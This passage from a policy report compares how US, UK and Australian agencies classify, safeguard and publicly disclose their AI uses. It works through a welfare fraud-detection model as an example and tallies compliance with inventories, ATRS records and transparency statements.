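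M-24-10 would have presumed this model to be rights-impacting, since fraud detection was on its list and the score significantly influences who loses money. Unless the Chief AI Officer ruled otherwise, the agency would have had to test whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Claimants who lost payments because of the AI would have received a notice and, where practicable, a human review. They could not have opted out, because M-24-10 exempted systems used solely against fraud. The agency would not have had to consult suspects about the model, but it was supposed to consider consulting civil society groups or other experts.

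Fraud detection remains on M-25-21's list. But the agency could borrow OPM's reasoning about hiring and argue that a caseworker who checks bank records and speaks to the claimant supplies an independent basis for the decision. None of the seven practices would then apply. This argument is incomplete because the model also chooses the 575 people whom the caseworker investigates. If it flags honest claimants from one group too often, they will face more questions and delays than others, even if the caseworker decides every case correctly. If the agency accepted that the model was high-impact, it would have to test and monitor the model and offer appeals where appropriate, but it would not have to tell claimants about the model.

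In Australia, the model would be in scope because it uses personal data, regardless of the caseworker's involvement. The agency would rate the risk itself. The inherent rating would probably be high, because people who may have little other income could lose their payments. A high rating would require senior oversight, a report to the DTA and yearly reviews. If the agency already used the model, it would have until 30 April 2027 to assess it.

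A British department would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment and consider the equality duty. The Playbook also calls for a person to validate high-risk decisions. If a caseworker approved nearly every flag, their review might not count as meaningful human involvement, in which case the legal protections for automated decisions would apply. The department would decide how to test the model and what error rate to tolerate.

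### How far US agencies have complied

M-24-10's safeguards had little time to work. The 2024 inventory, which listed 1,757 uses, was the first in which agencies had to identify rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Agencies that could not meet the safeguards deadline of 1 December 2024 had to ask for extensions by mid-October, as Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* noted. Vought rescinded M-24-10 four months after the deadline, so a use with a full one-year extension never had to meet the memorandum's requirements.

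Agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 reported uses for 2025 as high-impact, about one in eight, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, accounted for 215. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact and had downgraded several others. The two departments do different work, but a gap this large suggests that they also interpret the test differently.

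FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline of 3 April 2026. The answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* ranged from full compliance to silence:

- **Veterans Affairs** filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.
- **Labor** reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
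- **NASA** told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review.
- **The Environmental Protection Agency** reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- **Energy** reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory.
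- **Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security** had posted no updated inventories.

Some of the reclassifications may be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights. Agencies hardly used waivers, and few need one when they can reclassify a use so easily. The one waiver that FedScoop described covered a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

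Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards but had removed some. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, where the exemption can apply, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year while the public version still described it as not deployed.

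The update did include some improvements. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process as not applicable.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026, its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications for such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

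## Telling the public which AI is in use

A claimant whose payment stops cannot easily find out that a fraud model flagged the claim. Published information about government AI may be the only clue, and the three countries publish very different amounts. A British department writes a detailed record of each tool, an American agency fills in one spreadsheet row for each use, and an Australian agency publishes a single statement about all its AI.

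### What goes into a British record

According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), the ATRS covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact with the public directly. A tool can have significant influence just by scoring or sorting cases for an official, so the fraud model would need a record even if a caseworker reviewed every flag.

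The same software may need a record in one setting and not in another. A program that reads handwriting is out of scope in an archive but in scope if it reads application forms, because applicants with unusual handwriting could lose out. Copilot needs no record when officials use it to summarise meetings, but a tool that summarises consultation responses does. Models that forecast demand for a service are normally exempt because they do not influence decisions about individuals. The policy defines a tool as something that uses "complex algorithms", so arithmetic as simple as Robodebt's might fall outside even this broad test.

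The template has two tiers. Tier 1, for the general public, gives the tool's name, a short account of what it does and why, a web address and a team email address. Tier 2, for readers such as journalists and researchers, identifies the senior official responsible and any supplier, and covers the technical design, data, risks, the role of staff in decisions and how to appeal. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the guidance in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Getting the facts from suppliers and clearing the text with lawyers and press officers can add to that time.

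A department decides what to leave out by imagining that somebody has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. It publishes whatever it would release, and removes the rest or describes it in more general terms. For example, it could describe a fraud model's data broadly so that fraudsters could not learn how to avoid detection. It withholds the whole record only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should not overuse the exemption for commercial secrets, because companies that sell such tools to government should expect this much openness.

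The weakness of this test is that the request is hypothetical. Someone whose real request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner, but someone who finds no ATRS record cannot tell whether the tool is exempt, the department forgot to publish a record, or no such tool exists.

### How the records became mandatory

Sources date the British mandate to either 2024 or 2025 because the government introduced it in steps:

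| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | The ATRS begins as a voluntary standard |
| 6 February 2024 | The government announces that all departments must use it |
| March 2024 | The rollout begins; the first phase covers 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC |
| 17 December 2024 | The scope policy defines which bodies and tools the mandate covers |
| February 2025 | The rules on digital spending add a duty to publish records |
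| December 2025 | Deadline for departments to publish records of the tools they had identified by March |

The mandate also covers arm's-length bodies (public bodies with some independence from ministers) that provide services to the public or regularly deal with it. The ATRS is recommended but not required for councils and the rest of the public sector.

The spending rules help enforce the mandate. To comply with them, departments must publish a record for "any algorithmic tools involved in decision making with public impact", as PublicTechnology reported. A department that wants approval for a new system therefore has a reason to follow the ATRS. It has less incentive to do so for tools already in use, which may need no new approval. The quoted wording is also narrower than the ATRS, since it does not clearly include a chatbot that only answers questions.

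Departments were slow to respond. In March 2024, the repository held seven records, and only eight of 32 bodies told the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, that they always or usually complied (Computer Weekly). A year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress, noting that there were only 33 records in January 2025. In the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the rollout, explained that agreement in a meeting does not make teams submit records, and that they first have to find out which tools they have.

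The total number of ATRS records reached 59 by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026. *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that departments met their December 2025 target. But that target left out arm's-length bodies, which run many public services, and any tool that departments identified after March 2025. Without knowing how many government tools are in scope, nobody can work out what share the 125 records cover. In October 2025, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall noted in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* that many high-risk systems known to British campaigners were still missing from the records.

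It is also unclear whether the records increase trust. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of this question among its achievements for March 2026, but its summary gives no results. The summary says the evaluation analysed published records, which could show whether the records are clear but not whether people trust the government more after reading them. In an earlier study, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, members of the public wanted the information to be available but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publication might increase trust slightly. A better measure of the ATRS would be whether journalists and researchers can use it to find faulty tools.

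### What the American inventory includes and leaves out

Each entry in the US inventory of AI uses has up to 32 fields, nine of which apply only to deployed high-impact uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency must explain what problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces and what benefits the agency expects. The agency must also name any vendor, describe the data, and state whether the system uses personal information or demographic variables.

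The nine extra fields cover safeguards such as testing, independent review and appeals. Seven of them are multiple choice, and agencies are not asked for test results in any of them. An agency can therefore truthfully report that it tested a fraud model without revealing that the model wrongly flagged hundreds of people.

Apart from defence and intelligence, the main omission is basic and applied research not meant to produce a tool for the agency. Agencies report each of 20 common kinds of office use, such as drafting documents and writing code, only once, but a high-impact use needs its own row. They may withhold details that the law allows them to keep secret, but they may not withhold details to avoid embarrassment or because the public never sees the tool.

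Fifty-six agencies submitted the inventories that make up the 2025 total of 3,611 AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 41 agencies with individual uses, probably because the others had none to list.

Reports disagree on how fast the total grew because they start from different figures for 2024. Government Executive calculated growth of 105% from 1,757 uses. Brookings found 69%, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. The figure of 1,757 was probably an early count that missed late submissions, so about 70% is the better estimate of growth.

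Even that rate overstates the spread of AI. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development, its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, growth would be about 50%. Agencies had also already retired about 9% of all listed uses, and nearly 60% of those whose stage is known were pilots or still in development. However, the inventories omit AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

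The entries are least reliable for high-impact uses, where they matter most. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies also omit the identification numbers readers need to follow a use from one year to the next. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had given more detail about its safeguards in 2024. She accepted that the department might still be applying them, but readers can no longer check.

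### What an Australian statement must contain

The DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* asks for a high-level description of an agency's AI. Each agency must:

- explain why it does or does not use AI, and sort its current uses into standard categories;
- state whether the public may interact with AI directly, and whether AI may significantly affect the public;
- describe its monitoring and safeguards, and summarise how it complies with the policy;
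- give contact details for questions and safety concerns.

Agencies must write the statement in plain language and review it at least once a year. They do not have to list individual AI use cases.

Each Australian agency must create an internal register of its AI uses by 15 December 2026. Under the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*, the register's purpose is to let the accountable official record who is responsible for each use. The DTA allows agencies to publish their registers but does not require them to, and gives no reason for this choice.

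The case for keeping an Australian agency's whole register internal looks weak. Publishing it would take some staff time, but the agency will already have done most of the work by creating the register. Publication might also reveal how an agency detects fraud, but the UK and the US deal with that by withholding sensitive details.

### How many Australian agencies comply

Only 55 agencies met the first deadline, 28 February 2025, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. Estimates of later compliance range from 45% to 100%, mainly because researchers and the DTA disagree about which bodies must follow the policy.

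The same Australian centre, ADM+S, began looking for statements in August 2025. It used a list of 224 federal bodies from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the regulator for privacy and freedom of information. An automated web search retrieved the text of only 29 statements. A search of each body's website found links to 101, and the researchers reported compliance of about 45%. They acknowledged that some bodies on the list were not required to publish a statement.

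The DTA then gave the researchers its own list of 92 bodies, all of which it considered compliant. One of those bodies had closed in 2014. The full report, *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), analysed 110 statements and named 30 other bodies that the policy might bind but for which the researchers had found no statement.

The DTA considers those 30 bodies out of scope, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The DTA has a good case for at least some of them. The National Disability Insurance Agency and the Reserve Bank, for example, are corporate entities, and the policy only encourages such entities to take part. But that distinction is little help to disabled people who want to know whether AI affects their support.

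Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, also found 101 statements when they searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025. They meant to include only bodies that the policy binds, but they counted nearly twice as many bodies as the DTA, so they probably included many that the DTA leaves out.

| Count | Bodies with a statement | Bodies counted | Share |
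|---|---|---|---|
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues, October 2025 | 101 | 224 | 45% |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 101 | 173 | 58% |
| The DTA's list plus the 30 disputed bodies | 92 | 122 | 75% |
| The DTA's list, November 2025 | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| The DTA's announcement, March 2026 | 94 | 94 | 100% |

The March 2026 figures come from the DTA (2026), which also counted 20 voluntary statements. At the same time, the DTA published a central list of links to the statements, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended a month earlier. The list makes the statements much easier for the public to find.

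### What the statements leave unclear

A statement can comply with the standard and still reveal almost nothing. Weatherall and colleagues found that 19 of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased a sentence from the standard, denying that the public interacts with AI or is significantly affected by it "without human intervention". A reader cannot tell from this whether the agency keeps AI away from the public, uses it only in minor ways or has a person check the results. The current standard treats interaction and impact separately, but it still does not require agencies to state which decisions AI makes without a person, which the researchers had also recommended.

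Fourteen bodies stated that they used no AI. *AI transparency in government leaderboard*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, found this surprising because the policy's definition of AI covers common functions such as text-to-speech. Other agencies gave useful detail. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, for example, described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks for members of the public.

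Pan and colleagues found that the median statement had 498 words and required a college-level reader. Every statement discussed compliance with rules, but only 74% addressed the effect on the public. The researchers also used GPT-5 to judge whether the statements used simple words, and none passed. That result deserves less weight because GPT-5 flagged words as ordinary as "prepare" and passed only 6% of other government documents.

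A larger gap is that the statements cover AI but not all automation. In October 2025, OAIC staff searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to let computers make decisions, using the approach a member of the public might take. According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies (17%) disclosed automated decisions in the information that the Act requires them to publish. Outside evidence suggested that two more (9%) were using automation without disclosing it there.

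For the other 17 agencies (74%), the OAIC found no evidence either way. They might not use their legal powers, and the OAIC did not ask them, so the review does not show that they were hiding something. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* reported that one regulator calculated fees automatically, although it had denied using AI in decision-making in its statement. Both could be true, since software that follows fixed rules is not AI under the policy.

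Legislation will soon cover part of this gap. From 10 December 2026, many agencies must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies.

### What a claimant can learn

Three real entries show how the forms of disclosure differ for someone who depends on a public service. The British record covers the Warm Home Discount, a rebate on energy bills. The American entry covers a call-centre voice assistant that the Department of Veterans Affairs classed as high-impact. The Australian example is the *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* from Services Australia, the agency that pays most welfare benefits. For the British and American entries, the table mostly shows what the template or OMB's instructions require.

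| A claimant's question | UK record: Warm Home Discount | US row: VA VoiceBot | Services Australia's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI or algorithm do? | Issues rebates without an application | Handles calls; the row must describe its outputs | Broad categories, such as "Compliance and fraud detection" |
| What data does it use? | Must describe the data | Must describe training and test data, and state whether the use involves personal information | No details |
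| Who supplied it? | Must name any supplier | Must name any vendor | No details |
| Has anyone tested it? | Must describe risks and how the department reduces them | Multiple-choice answer, once deployed | General promise of trials before use |
| How can I object? | Must explain appeals | Must state whether an appeal process exists, once deployed | Email address for enquiries |

The British record would be the most useful if something went wrong. A household that expected a rebate but did not get one could see what kind of data the tool uses and check whether its own details were out of date. A veteran could learn from the American entry that the department considers the voice assistant high-impact, but not how often it misunderstands callers.

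Services Australia gives the clearest reassurance, stating "We do not use AI to process claims." It adds that people make the final decisions when AI assists. But it also lists "Decision making and administrative action" among its uses of automation and AI, without naming a system. Someone whose payment stopped could not tell from this whether a model had selected them for review, or how carefully an official had checked the model's output. The agency also automates some repetitive work behind payments, so software may handle part of a claim even if AI does not.
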